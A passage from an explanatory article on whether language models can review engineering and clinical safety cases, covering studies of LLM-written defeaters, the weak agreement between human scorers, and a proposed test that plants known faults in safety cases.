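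Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. Much better models have appeared since, so the study's error rates are out of date. A newer model would not fix the study's other limitation, which is that it had no agreed list of the faults in each case. The researchers could therefore rate how informative and useful a review seemed, but could not calculate what share of the faults it had found.

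Language models can also write defeaters, but someone then has to decide which ones are worth pursuing. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) used 171 machine-written defeaters from an earlier study of a car's cruise control and a safety system at the Large Hadron Collider. Two people had scored how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They gave the same score to the reasons in 42 of 75 cruise-control defeaters, which is about what chance would produce.

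Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to do the scoring. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. But the software learned from defeaters on which the two people had agreed, which are probably easier to judge. It can apply their standard more consistently, but that doesn't show the standard is right.

A developer can still use a language model to suggest doubts about a safety case, because a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to dismiss it. Developers would need much stronger evidence to rely on the model to approve a case. Researchers could plant known faults in clinical safety cases, such as a hazard with no control or test data that includes patients from the training data, and count how many the model finds and how many false ones it reports. Until a model has done well on such a test, a review in which it finds no problems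 should add little to anyone's confidence in the case.
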